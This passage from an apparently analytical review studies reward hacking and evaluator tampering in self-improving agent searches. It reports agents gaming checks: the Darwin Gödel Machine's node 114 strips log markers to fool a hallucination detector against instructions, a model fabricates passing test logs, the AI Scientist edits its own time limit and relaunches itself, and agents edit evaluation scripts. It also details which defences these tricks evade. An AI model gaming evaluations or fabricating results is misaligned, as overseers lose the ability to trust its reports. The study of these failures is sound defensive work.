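Moser and colleagues also show how to recover the guarantee. If the gate runs each program for a limited time and the number of proposals is finite, it can test them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. But "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit, and they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one. In the sorting example, each edit might make sorting slightly faster for short lists but slower for lists too long to test within the time limit.

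### From the contents of a space to the odds of a search

Whether an exploit matters in practice depends on how often the search proposes it. Suppose that 1% of the proposals in a narrow space are real improvements and none are exploits. In a wide space, 2% are real improvements and 0.1% are exploits. If the proposals are independent, the chance of at least one event of probability $p$ in $n$ proposals is

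$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| | After 100 proposals | After 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow space: at least one improvement | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Wide space: at least one improvement | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Wide space: at least one exploit | 10% | 63% |
| Wide space: at least one improvement and no exploit | 79% | 37% |

After 100 proposals, the wide space looks like the better choice. After 1,000, both searches have almost certainly found an improvement, so the wide space has lost its advantage and has probably also produced an exploit.

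How much damage an exploit does depends on how the search selects designs. Suppose exploits score higher than any real improvement, as stored answers do. A greedy search, which always keeps the highest scorer, then takes the first exploit it finds, and no later improvement can displace it, even if improvements outnumber exploits twenty to one. In their audit of harness tampering, Wang and colleagues point out that the damage from tampering can accumulate, unlike that from cheating on a single task, because later designs inherit the altered code.

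With greedy selection, the chance that the wide search ends with a real improvement is $0.999^n - 0.979^n$. This chance peaks at about 82% after roughly 150 proposals, and at about 170 proposals the narrow search overtakes the wide one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a peak the hacking threshold, the point beyond which stronger optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward. For the family of methods it analyses, the average true reward only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once as optimisation strengthens.

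The example leaves out two things that favour the wide space. Improvements in the wide space might be much larger, such as radix sort rather than a better cutoff, and someone might notice the exploit and remove it. The example also assumes that the odds stay fixed, but in a real search each accepted edit changes what the model proposes next, and one exploit in the archive might make similar ones more likely.

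*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) separates two quantities that discussions of Goodhart's law often conflate. The gap between the proxy and true quality is a property of the evaluator, while the pressure on that gap depends on how aggressively a system searches. The width of the space is a third quantity. In the example, the evaluator and the space stay the same as the number of proposals grows from 100 to 1,000, so the rise in risk from 10% to 63% comes only from the added pressure.

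### Three kinds of error and a missing fourth

Learning theory offers another way to count the costs of a wider space. The approximation error that Gan and colleagues used to compare text with code is one of three parts. As before, $R$ is the expected loss and $\pi^*$ the ideal policy. Let $h^*$ be the best harness in the space, $\hat h$ the harness with the best results on the available feedback, and $\tilde h$ the harness that the search actually returns. Then

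$$R(\tilde h) - R(\pi^*) = \underbrace{R(h^*) - R(\pi^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{generalisation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde h) - R(\hat h)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Widening the space can reduce the approximation error but never increase it. Generalisation error arises when limited feedback makes the wrong design look best, and it tends to grow with the space because more designs could score well by chance. Optimisation error arises when the search fails to find the design that looks best, and a wider space can raise or lower it.

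Gan and colleagues saw signs of the second cost when they gave an assistant more and more statements about its user's preferences. The statements came from earlier interactions, and all of them were relevant. The rate of violations fell from about 0.77 with no statements to 0.20 with ten, then rose to between 0.25 and 0.27 with 20 to 150. They explain the rise with a simplified model in which $n$ pieces of feedback have to support $L$ statements, and each piece is right with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$. The average generalisation error is then at most

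$$L\,e^{-2\gamma^2\lfloor n/L\rfloor}$$

where $\lfloor n/L\rfloor$ is the number of pieces per statement, rounded down. With 150 pieces of feedback that are right 80% of the time, this limit is about 0.02 for five statements and 0.67 for ten. These are upper limits, so the true errors could be much smaller. The longer memories also repeated statements from a fixed pool, so some of the harm may have come from clutter.

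None of the three parts describes tampering well. If a harness falsifies its own feedback, it gets the best recorded results and becomes $\hat h$, and its poor performance counts as generalisation error. The sum is still correct, but the usual remedy for generalisation error, more data, would not help, because the harness would record a false success on every extra task.

A separate term for measurement fixes this. Keep $\hat h$ for the harness that would look best to an unaltered evaluator, and let $\check h$ be the harness with the best recorded results. The extra term is

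$$R(\check h) - R(\hat h)$$

and the optimisation error becomes $R(\tilde h) - R(\check h)$. If no design can alter the evaluator, its inputs or its records, the extra term is zero. Shah and Kathrotia build this condition into their formal statement of harness search, which assumes an external, read-only verifier. A badly designed test can also mislead however many times it runs, but designers can at least study its rule before the search begins. With tampering, an edit can change the rule itself.

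### Capacity and its limits

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a broader result on generalisation, for a learner that can change the family of predictors it chooses from, for instance by adding higher powers to a polynomial. The paper measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. If a family can produce any pattern of answers on 50 tasks, a perfect score on those 50 gives no information about the next one.

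Their theorem concerns the reachable family, the set of all predictors the learner could reach through its own rule for accepting changes. A finite sample is enough to learn reliably under any task distribution if and only if the VC dimension of this whole family is bounded. If changes can keep adding capacity without limit, no fixed amount of data is enough in every case, even if every change looked like an improvement when the learner accepted it.

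They also propose a rule with two gates. The first accepts a change only if it lowers the error on a separate validation set by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. The second requires the new predictors to stay within a family of capacity $K$, fixed in advance. With $n$ validation examples and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the margin for chance is of the order of

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

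With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$. Under the formula, a more expressive space requires more validation examples. If $K$ is large and quadruples, the learner needs about four times as many to detect improvements of the same size.

If each program gives a fixed answer to each task, a space of programs up to $b$ bits long has a VC dimension of at most $b$, so a length limit bounds capacity. But a ten-kilobyte agent harness is 80,000 bits long, and the experiments described earlier used as few as 40 tasks, which is far too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee. Such searches still need not overfit, because the theorem covers the worst possible distribution of tasks, and large neural networks regularly generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts.

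The theorem concerns generalisation and doesn't cover tampering. It assumes that the training and validation examples are independent, unaltered draws from the same distribution, and the rule works only if the learner can't weaken the gates. A cap on capacity wouldn't prevent tampering, because the two-line edit that falsifies an agent's accuracy would fit under almost any limit on code length.

### What happens when agents get more tools

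Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, connect expressiveness to gaming through the number of tools an agent has. Their model comes from the economics of employment, where workers paid for what their employer can measure neglect the rest of the job. An agent's output has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluator covers only $K$ of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all $N$. It acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

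$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is the quality's true importance, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$ is the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour. Qualities outside the evaluation get less weight than they deserve, so the agent tends to neglect them, and the overall result is worse than the ideal division of effort would give.

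Tools enter through the number of qualities. Each of $T$ tools adds at least one, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. If a fixed share $\alpha$ of all pairs interact,

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

The number of qualities therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly, the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the evaluator covers two qualities per tool. It then covers 20 of 55 qualities (36%) with 10 tools, but 200 of 5,050 (4%) with 100 tools.

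This follows from the model's assumptions, but they are debatable. If each new tool interacts with only a handful of others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage needn't fall. The model also assumes that some qualities don't affect the score. One objection is that a single end-to-end test can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator behind it. That reply isn't convincing, because a weighted sum of all $N$ qualities is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort ideally.

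They also claim that gaming becomes more severe as coverage falls, without limit. Their proof relies on a relationship between severity and coverage that their earlier proposition doesn't establish, and the opposite happens in a simple case within their own model. Suppose all qualities matter equally, quality rises with the square root of effort, $\lambda$ is one half, and the evaluator covers only one quality and gives it its true weight. The loss compared with the ideal is 3.5% with 10 qualities and 0.5% with 100. Coverage falls from 10% to 1%, but the loss shrinks because the measured quality takes only a little effort away from each of the others. If the weight on the measured quality instead equals the number of qualities, the loss rises from 45% to 80%. The claim may therefore hold in some systems, but it needs an extra assumption about how evaluators weight what they measure.

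Wang and Huang also conjecture that agents above some level of capability would start to weaken the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. Their main prediction, that the same model should do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools, is easier to test.

### What the theory leaves open

None of these results shows how often a real search finds exploits. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and the 0.1% in the numerical example was invented. Researchers in automated program repair have counted correct patches and patches that only pass the tests in narrower and wider spaces, but no one can derive such numbers for a new system from theory alone.

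The rate depends partly on what the language model tends to propose. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of reward hacking. Under that definition, a proxy is something that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy does. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but the correlation can break down once a program optimises speed. The definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely reaches.

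In a search over agents, the model's usual edits play a similar role to the base policy. The risk of tampering can therefore be very different for two models searching the same space with the same evaluator. A model that almost never proposes edits to the clock may run for thousands of rounds without tampering, while another might try it in the first ten. The risk can also change during a search, because each accepted edit takes the agent further from the code its designers had in mind when they wrote the tests.

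The strength of the evaluator matters too. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes its own evaluator for tasks involving tools, freezes it, and only then searches for better workflows. The evaluator correctly judged 113 of 122 held-out results, but three results that it accepted failed an external check. A search can exploit wrong acceptances, while wrong rejections can make it miss some improvements. An evaluator's error rate on ordinary results may badly understate the problem, because a search that keeps the highest scorers will accumulate results that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

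## What happened when agents could edit a time limit or the markers that exposed their hallucinations?

In 2024, the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research pipeline, tried to extend the time limit on its own experiments. In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score on a hallucination test by removing the markers that the test relied on. Both systems could edit code freely, but only the second incident clearly fooled an evaluator.

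### What the AI Scientist could edit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system meant to automate machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A person supplies a template, a small program that runs a simple experiment, such as training a little language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes a research idea, and a coding assistant called Aider edits the template to test it. An outer program then runs the experiment. If the run crashes or takes too long, the outer program returns the error to Aider, which has up to four attempts to fix the code. After at most five experiments, the system writes a paper. The whole process costs less than $15 per paper.

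The AI Scientist searched over experiments rather than rewriting its own harness, so it is only an analogy for automated agent design. Its search space was still very expressive, because Aider could change anything in the experiment file. Lu and colleagues wanted this freedom. They argue that earlier efforts to automate research relied on carefully restricted search spaces, which took a lot of expertise to design and limited what a search could discover.

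They also ran the code with minimal sandboxing, so little separated it from the rest of the computer. In one run, Aider added a system call to the experiment file that launched the same file again. Each copy started another, and the processes piled up until a person had to step in. In another run, an edit saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update, which used nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, reports that one of these edits raised the limit from two hours to four.

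The lack of guardrails allowed the system to rewrite the file in useful ways as well as harmful ones. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create the results folder in one of their templates, and the system fixed the error in every run that went on to produce a paper. It also added plots and measurements that no template contained.

### Did it rewrite its own constraints?

Sakana AI announced that its system was "modifying and launching its own execution script". Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* summarizes the more dramatic version that later became popular, in which the AI ran out of time to write a good paper and "hacked itself to remove the limit". The post's author could find only one person who had examined the case in depth, Jimmy Koppel, who was unimpressed.

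Even the news reports differ in how they describe the change. Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* quotes the technology site Ars Technica as reporting that the system began "modifying its own code". In NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), the same sentence reads "attempting to modify its own experiment code". Ars Technica probably revised its wording, and the weaker version fits the evidence better.

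A critic who compared Sakana AI's screenshots with the released code explained why. In the released system, Aider is supposed to change the code in an experiment file. An enclosing program, which Aider can't edit, sends the prompts, runs the experiment file and stops it when time runs out. The edited time limit in the screenshot is in the experiment file. It resembles the code in the released templates that records when an experiment starts, and looks nothing like the enclosing program's timer.

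The critic also found no instruction in the released prompts to leave the time limit alone. The prompt told Aider that "we" would run a certain command after each change, and that the proposed change must use this command format. The critic thought the relaunch happened because the model misread this as a request to add the command to the file. The model's explanation in the screenshot, that its edit will start the next experiment automatically, fits that reading. Dharna and colleagues also place the system call inside the experiment script.

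None of the released templates contains the time limit from the screenshot, so the edit probably came from an earlier version of the system, and the released code doesn't show how that version enforced the limit. If the experiment file enforced it, the edit could have worked, but the designers had put the limit in a file they had told the system to rewrite. If the enclosing program enforced it, the edit would not have changed the actual limit. In both cases, the system tried to raise a time limit in a file it was free to edit, which doesn't support the claim that the AI Scientist rewrote the program that controlled it.

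The time-limit edits aren't clear examples of exploits either. The limit saved computing time, and the system didn't rank experiments by what they achieved in two hours, so a longer run might have been a better experiment. In Karpathy's autoresearch, by contrast, the five-minute limit keeps the results comparable, and an edit that extended training to ten minutes could raise the score without improving the code. The relaunch that created endless copies and the checkpoints that filled the disk look more like ordinary bugs, since neither helps produce a better paper.

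### Sandboxing in the 2026 version

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published the research in *Nature* in March 2026 as *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. They describe the original version, which still stops each experiment after 7,200 seconds (two hours), and a version without templates, which writes its experiment code from scratch and has one hour per run. They don't discuss sandboxing in the main text or methods, but they call for more research on safety and refer readers to the supplementary material for the risks.

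The preprint gives more detail. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) still describe minimal direct sandboxing, recount the relaunch and strongly recommend strict sandboxing to anyone who runs the system. Their account is hard to reconcile with that of Dharna and colleagues, who place the same events in a "controlled sandbox", even though the two papers share authors. Perhaps Dharna and colleagues use "sandbox" loosely, for any setup with a time limit, but a time limit alone doesn't stop code from filling a disk or starting other programs.

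The version that wrote code from scratch had a wider search space than the one that used templates, but neither the main text nor the methods reports how often each version tried to change a limit. Even with those counts, a comparison would not isolate the effect of the wider space, because the two versions also used different models and search procedures.

### What would have stopped these edits?

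If The AI Scientist had searched only over a fixed list of settings, such as learning rate and model size, none of the three problems could have occurred, because no such setting can launch a program or extend a time limit. But the system also couldn't have repaired the missing folder or tested an idea that needed new code, which was the point of the project.

Much smaller restrictions would have dealt with most of the trouble. Designers can enforce the time limit only in the enclosing program, as the released code does, so that no timer inside an experiment can extend its run. The relaunch illustrates one gap in this approach. If the enclosing program stops only the process it started, copies launched by that process may keep running.

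*AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a later automated research system, closes this gap by running each experiment in its own container, an isolated software environment that the system deletes afterwards. The container has a time limit, usually five to ten minutes, and 8 gigabytes of memory. Before the run, a checker scans the code and rejects certain commands that start other programs. According to Dharna and colleagues, the AI Scientist relaunched itself with an `os.system` call, which the checker forbids, so the checker would have rejected that edit. It would also reject a legitimate experiment that needed to start another program.

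Neither measure directly limits disk space. The research agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which carries out studies with human participants, has a hard storage limit of the kind that could have stopped the checkpoints well short of a terabyte. It can also set its own time limit up to a fixed ceiling, which is sensible because some analyses need longer. Raising the limit from two hours to four would be an ordinary request under a four-hour ceiling, but would have no effect if the ceiling were two hours.

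### Imaginary tool calls

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a different problem because its agents sometimes made up the results of commands that had never run. A language model can't run a command itself, so it writes a request, the agent's code runs the command, and the result comes back to the model. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind these agents, sometimes wrote both the request and the result as ordinary text.

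An appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reproduces one of these imaginary tool calls. The model generated a fake log in which six tests on Django, a framework for building websites, all passed in 0.001 seconds. The output attributes this suspicious speed to the tests only imitating the database program and never running it. Sakana AI notes that such logs become part of the model's context, so the agent later proceeded as if its code had passed real tests.

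A fake log doesn't directly improve an agent's benchmark score, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code. It mainly misleads the agent, which stops looking for bugs it thinks it has ruled out. To find out whether the search could fix this, Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual proxy score with one for avoiding hallucinations.

Whenever a tool really runs, the agent's code adds markers to the log. A model that imitates the log tends to copy the markers too, so their detector searches the text the model wrote. Any markers there indicate a fake call.

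Each task is worth up to 2 points. An agent gets the first point if the detector finds no hallucination. Only then can it get the second, which requires that every call to the model used a tool. If both points are all or nothing, the score over three tasks is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i\,(1+u_i)$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the detector finds no fake calls on task $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is 1 if the model used a tool every time and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues considered three tasks enough because an agent that hallucinates on one is likely to hallucinate on others. The search ran for 150 iterations, nearly twice as many as in the main experiments.

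### A partial fix and a perfect score

Node 96, one of the resulting agents, scored 1.67, the second-highest score in the archive, and Zhang and colleagues judged that it had partly fixed the problem. Its lineage began with better logging, so that the agent could recognise fake calls more reliably. Later edits tried several ways of dealing with these calls, including deleting a claimed tool call from the model's text if the tool had not run.

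Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. The crucial edit changed how the agent logged its tool calls. For a command that runs some tests, the change looks roughly like this:

| Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|
| Marker for "tool used", followed by the tool's name | One record labelled "tool invocation", which contains the name, the input and the result |
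| Marker for "tool input", followed by the command | |
| Marker for "tool result", followed by the test results | |

The edit also replaced the marker for the model's reply to the result. The detector searches for the old markers, and the new log no longer contains any for the model to copy. The model can still invent test results, but the detector will miss them. Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers. A comment in the code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format. The log loses nothing useful, and a programmer might make the same edit to tidy up.

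The paper doesn't explain how node 114 also earned the second point on every task, which depended on real tool use. Removing the markers may have disrupted that check too, or the agent may have used its tools each time.

On the all-or-nothing reading, an average of 1.67 over three tasks must come from scores of 2, 2 and 1. Node 96 would then have passed the hallucination check on all three tasks and missed one point for tool use. So the agent with the real improvement came second by one point on one task. Such a reversal makes a proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

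Neither agent leaves the markers that would expose a fake tool call. Node 96 deletes them along with the call, but it first checks whether the tool ran, so the agent no longer mistakes an invented result for a real one. The detector can't distinguish the two agents, so someone had to read the code. Sakana AI says this was easy because the archive records every change in an agent's lineage.

### Hiding the checking functions

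Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for hallucinations from the agents during self-modification, after finding that gaming happened more often when the agents could read them. This is better evidence about read access than METR's comparison of RE-Bench with HCAST, because the system was the same and the goal apparently was too. However, Zhang and colleagues don't report rates or the number of runs they compared, so the effect could be large or small.

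Node 114 appeared while the functions were hidden, so hiding them didn't prevent gaming altogether. This may be because the instruction to leave the markers alone revealed that something depended on them. But the search could have found the exploit without that clue, since an edit that removed the markers for any reason, even to tidy the log, would have received the same perfect score.

### A protected detector with an editable input

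The agent couldn't edit the detector, but it could edit the code that wrote the markers the detector needed. Node 114 is therefore a case of tampering with an evaluator's input, which protecting the evaluator's code doesn't prevent. The time limit in the released AI Scientist doesn't have this weakness. The enclosing program uses its own clock and needs no information from the experiment, so editing the experiment can't make a run appear shorter than it was.

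In this case, the freedom to edit the logging code allowed both a real improvement and an exploit. Making that code read-only would have ruled out node 114's trick, but it would probably also have blocked the early steps towards node 96, whose lineage began by improving the logging.

Restricting the search to prompts would have had a similar drawback. It would have kept agents from removing markers from the log, but also from adding node 96's filter. Prompt changes might still have helped agents evade the detector. For example, if a prompt told the model to describe test results in its own words, an invented result without markers would pass the first check. The requirement to use a tool every time would catch some of these invented results, but not one accompanied by an unrelated tool call.

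A more targeted remedy would be for the program that runs the tools to keep a second record of calls that the agent can't change. If that record showed 20 commands and the agent's log contained no markers, the evaluator could declare the test invalid instead of awarding full marks. Agents could still improve their logging as long as they kept the markers, so node 96's approach might still be allowed. This check would have caught node 114, but it wouldn't catch an agent that kept the markers for real calls and stripped them from the model's text. To catch that, the evaluator would need a way to recognise fake calls without markers.

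### How common was this, and was it deliberate?

Neither case shows how often agents behaved this way. The AI Scientist produced hundreds of papers in a week, and every 100 papers could involve up to 500 experiments and 2,000 attempts at repair. Lu and colleagues say only that the system tried to extend the time limit "in some cases". Without a count of these cases and of the timeouts that prompted them, we can't tell whether the behaviour was very rare or quite common.

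The Darwin Gödel Machine's appendix describes one exploit in a run of 150 iterations. Even if that was the only one, and edits were independent and equally likely to be exploits, the 95% confidence interval for that likelihood would run from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 27. Edits aren't independent, though, because each agent inherits its parent's code. There may also have been more exploits, since Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", and an exploit with a mediocre score would have been easy to overlook.

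Collections of anecdotes can't fill this gap, because their compilers choose cases that are surprising. Dharna and colleagues come closest to a comparison when they report a remark by Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches over programs to solve mathematical problems. Novikov's impression was that asking a language model for code that a computer then runs is particularly prone to reward hacking, probably more so than evolving more restricted kinds of objects. One FunSearch program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. An experienced researcher's impression lends some support to the claimed trade-off, but Novikov gave no figures for either kind of search.

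The evidence of intent is also weak. When the AI Scientist's experiment ran out of time, the model treated the limit as an error to fix, much as an inexperienced programmer might. Nothing in the released prompts distinguished the limit from the rest of the file. Node 114 is more worrying because the agent violated an explicit instruction. But the model may have lost track of that instruction while reorganising the log, and we can't tell from the code whether it expected the edit to fool the detector.

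If the AI Scientist misunderstood what it was allowed to change, one more sentence in the prompt might have fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues had included such a sentence in their prompt, but their search still produced node 114.

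## What happens to gaming when the space or the agent's access is changed on purpose?

A direct test of the trade-off would run the same search several times with the same model, evaluator and budget, expand what it can edit each time, and count the real improvements and the exploits. The closest test comes from automated program repair, where a program searches for a change to source code that fixes a bug.

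### More possible repairs, fewer correct ones

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studies two program repair systems, SPR and Prophet. Each system takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to cause the failure, favouring those that run in failing tests but not in passing ones. It then builds patches at the top-ranked statements from a fixed set of changes, such as adding a condition to an `if` or swapping one variable for another, and runs the tests on each patched program.

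A patch is *plausible* if it passes every test, and *correct* only if it fixes the bug. Suppose a shop's program crashes on empty orders, and the only failing test is an empty order from customer 7. A correct patch skips the faulty step when the order is empty. A patch that skips the step for customer 7 is also plausible, as long as no other test involves that customer, but it is an exploit because it doesn't fix the bug. SPR and Prophet couldn't change the tests, so none of their false fixes involved tampering.

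Long and Rinard widened the search space in two ways. They let the systems patch the top 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements, and they added two extensions to the menu. Conditions in the standard menu could only check whether a variable equaled a constant. One extension added "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. The other allowed the systems to replace a value with a small expression, such as the sum of two variables. Combining these options gave 16 configurations, or 1,104 search spaces across 69 real bugs from eight open-source programs. Only 24 of the bugs had a correct patch in any of these spaces. Long and Rinard ran both systems on those 24 bugs in every configuration, for 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

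Correct patches were very rare. No bug had more than four in any space, and most of the 24 had at most one. For every program except php, the interpreter for the PHP language, plausible patches were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. The results for Prophet, summed over all eight programs, show what happened as the space grew:

| What Prophet could change | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | False fix found first | Nothing found in 12 hours |
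|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 statements | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The last three columns count only bugs that had a correct patch in that space. Prophet fixed three more bugs when the space widened from 100 to 200 statements. No further expansion increased the number of correct repairs. The widest space contained correct patches for five more bugs than the standard one, but Prophet fixed nine fewer with it. SPR followed the same pattern, with 9 correct repairs at 100 statements, 11 at 200 and 7 in the widest space.

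Long and Rinard give two reasons. A larger space takes longer to test, and it contains more false fixes that can turn up before the correct patch. The table suggests that the two ways of widening the space caused different problems. Going from 200 to 2,000 statements gave Prophet more than ten times as many patch templates to try. It ran out of time on four bugs, but false fixes blocked only one more correct patch. Allowing richer conditions at 200 statements caused no timeouts but doubled the number of correct patches blocked by false fixes, from four to eight.

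The richer conditions are the best evidence here that expressiveness itself can increase gaming. They made no new bugs fixable at 200 statements. Outside php, Prophet found 10,968 plausible patches in 12 hours with them, up from 2,564 without them, but the number of correct patches fell from seven to six. A condition only has to be true in the failing tests and false wherever it would break a passing one. The more comparisons a system can write, the more of them will meet these requirements by accident.

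php was the exception because its evaluator was much stronger. It came with 8,471 tests, while the other programs had between 12 and 773. Prophet found only tens of plausible patches per php bug, and for three php bugs every plausible patch was correct. Richer conditions raised the total from 285 to 447, a much smaller increase than elsewhere. But even here they doubled the number of blocked bugs, from three to six. In the widest space Prophet fixed only 4 php bugs, down from 10, mostly because it ran out of time. A better evaluator therefore reduced the number of false fixes but didn't make a large space cheap to search. The comparison is also between different programs, so php's tests may not explain the whole difference.

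The order in which a system tries patches also mattered. SPR orders them by handwritten rules, while Prophet learned from human repairs which patches tend to be correct. With the same tests and patches available, this gave Prophet 15 correct repairs to SPR's 11 in the standard space, but the advantage disappeared in the widest space.

These experiments come closer to a direct test than anything else in this section, but they have limits. Long and Rinard ran the systems only on bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the search spaces, so the results don't show how many false fixes a wider space produces for the other 45 bugs. SPR and Prophet also work through a list of templates, while a language model is much more selective about what it proposes, which could make false fixes either rarer or more common.

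### Finer actions and larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when a reinforcement learning agent with a flawed proxy reward becomes more capable. They describe an agent's optimisation power as its effective search space of policies, which depends on the size of its neural network, the length of training, and how finely it can act and observe. They built nine flawed proxies for an Atari game and simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, then trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

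Of these changes, action resolution comes closest to changing only the search space. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars, and Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size. A smaller step gives the agent more accelerations to choose from. If each step is half the previous one, every coarse policy is still available, so the spaces are nested as described earlier. With the network size fixed, the true reward fell as the step size shrank, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

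This is an odd sort of gaming because the proxy didn't rise, so the policies learned with finer control weren't strictly exploits. Finer control may have given the agent more policies with the same proxy score, and the agent may have drifted to worse ones.

Larger networks produced more familiar exploits. In one task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The intended objective was a short average commute with little hard acceleration, but the proxy used average speed in place of commute time. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which far outnumbered the stopped car, never had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

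Pan and colleagues found that the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size for four of the nine proxies. They call these shifts phase transitions. Such shifts make it harder to rely on testing a narrow version of a system first and then widening it gradually, because a trend that looks harmless at small sizes gives little warning of the drop. For a fifth proxy, in insulin dosing, the true reward fell without a sudden shift. Larger networks reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, which raised the cost of treatment.

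With the other four proxies, Pan and colleagues saw no such harm. One proxy rewarded a plane in the Atari game for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, the intended objective. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.) So a more capable agent can do better or worse on the intended objective, depending on the proxy.

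Network size is also an imperfect measure of the search space. A larger network can represent more policies, but it may also be better at finding one that scores highly on the proxy, which adds optimisation pressure. Longer training adds only pressure, since the set of possible policies stays the same. In the Atari game, longer training raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues list that game's proxy, which under-penalised jerky movement, among the four harmless ones, apparently because they judged harm by the effect of network size.

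### Opening and locking the evaluator

Neither of these experiments let the search change its evaluator. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) allowed this in a benchmark where language-model agents edit code that trains a machine-learning model. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify small images and judge whether film reviews were positive. For each task, the agent's workspace contained the training script, evaluation script and data.

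The benchmark separates two ways to cheat. An agent can tamper with the evaluation script so that it reports a better score, or it can let the training script read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen ran every task under four sets of permissions. The first restricted nothing. The second computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation script, kept outside the workspace, instead of the agent's copy. The third blocked the training script from reading test data, and the fourth combined both defences.

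They first ran scripted attacks, which tried both kinds of cheating every time, and then agents whose prompt only asked them to improve the metric. There were 120 scripted runs and 240 unscripted runs for each set of permissions and each of two language models. The results were the same for both models:

| Permissions | Scripted attack altered the score | Scripted attack trained on test data | Unscripted agent cheated |
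|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the scripted results, each defence closed one route and left the other fully open. Some of the zeros follow from the design, because editing the workspace copy can't affect a score that comes from a clean copy. For that route, the experiment mainly confirms that the lock works as intended. The block on test data might let some reads through despite its zero, since Atinafu and Cohen note that their file monitoring can miss reads by other programs that the training script starts.

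The unscripted agents are more interesting because nobody told them to touch the evaluator. They edited it in half of their runs and never tried to train on the test data. However, the 50% figure is suspicious. It combines equal numbers of runs from two types of agent, "naive" and "instruction", which Atinafu and Cohen don't report separately. If one type edited the evaluator in every run and the other never did, the combined rate would be exactly half for both models. If instead each run had an independent 50% chance of an edit, exactly 120 edits in 240 runs would happen only about 5% of the time. The published figure may be rounded, so this isn't proof. But if the rate does reflect how one type of agent was set up, we can learn very little from it about how often language models tamper.

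The models were also small and old. TinyLlama has 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 has 7 billion, far fewer than models used for serious agent searches have. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, which would include accidental edits by a weak model.

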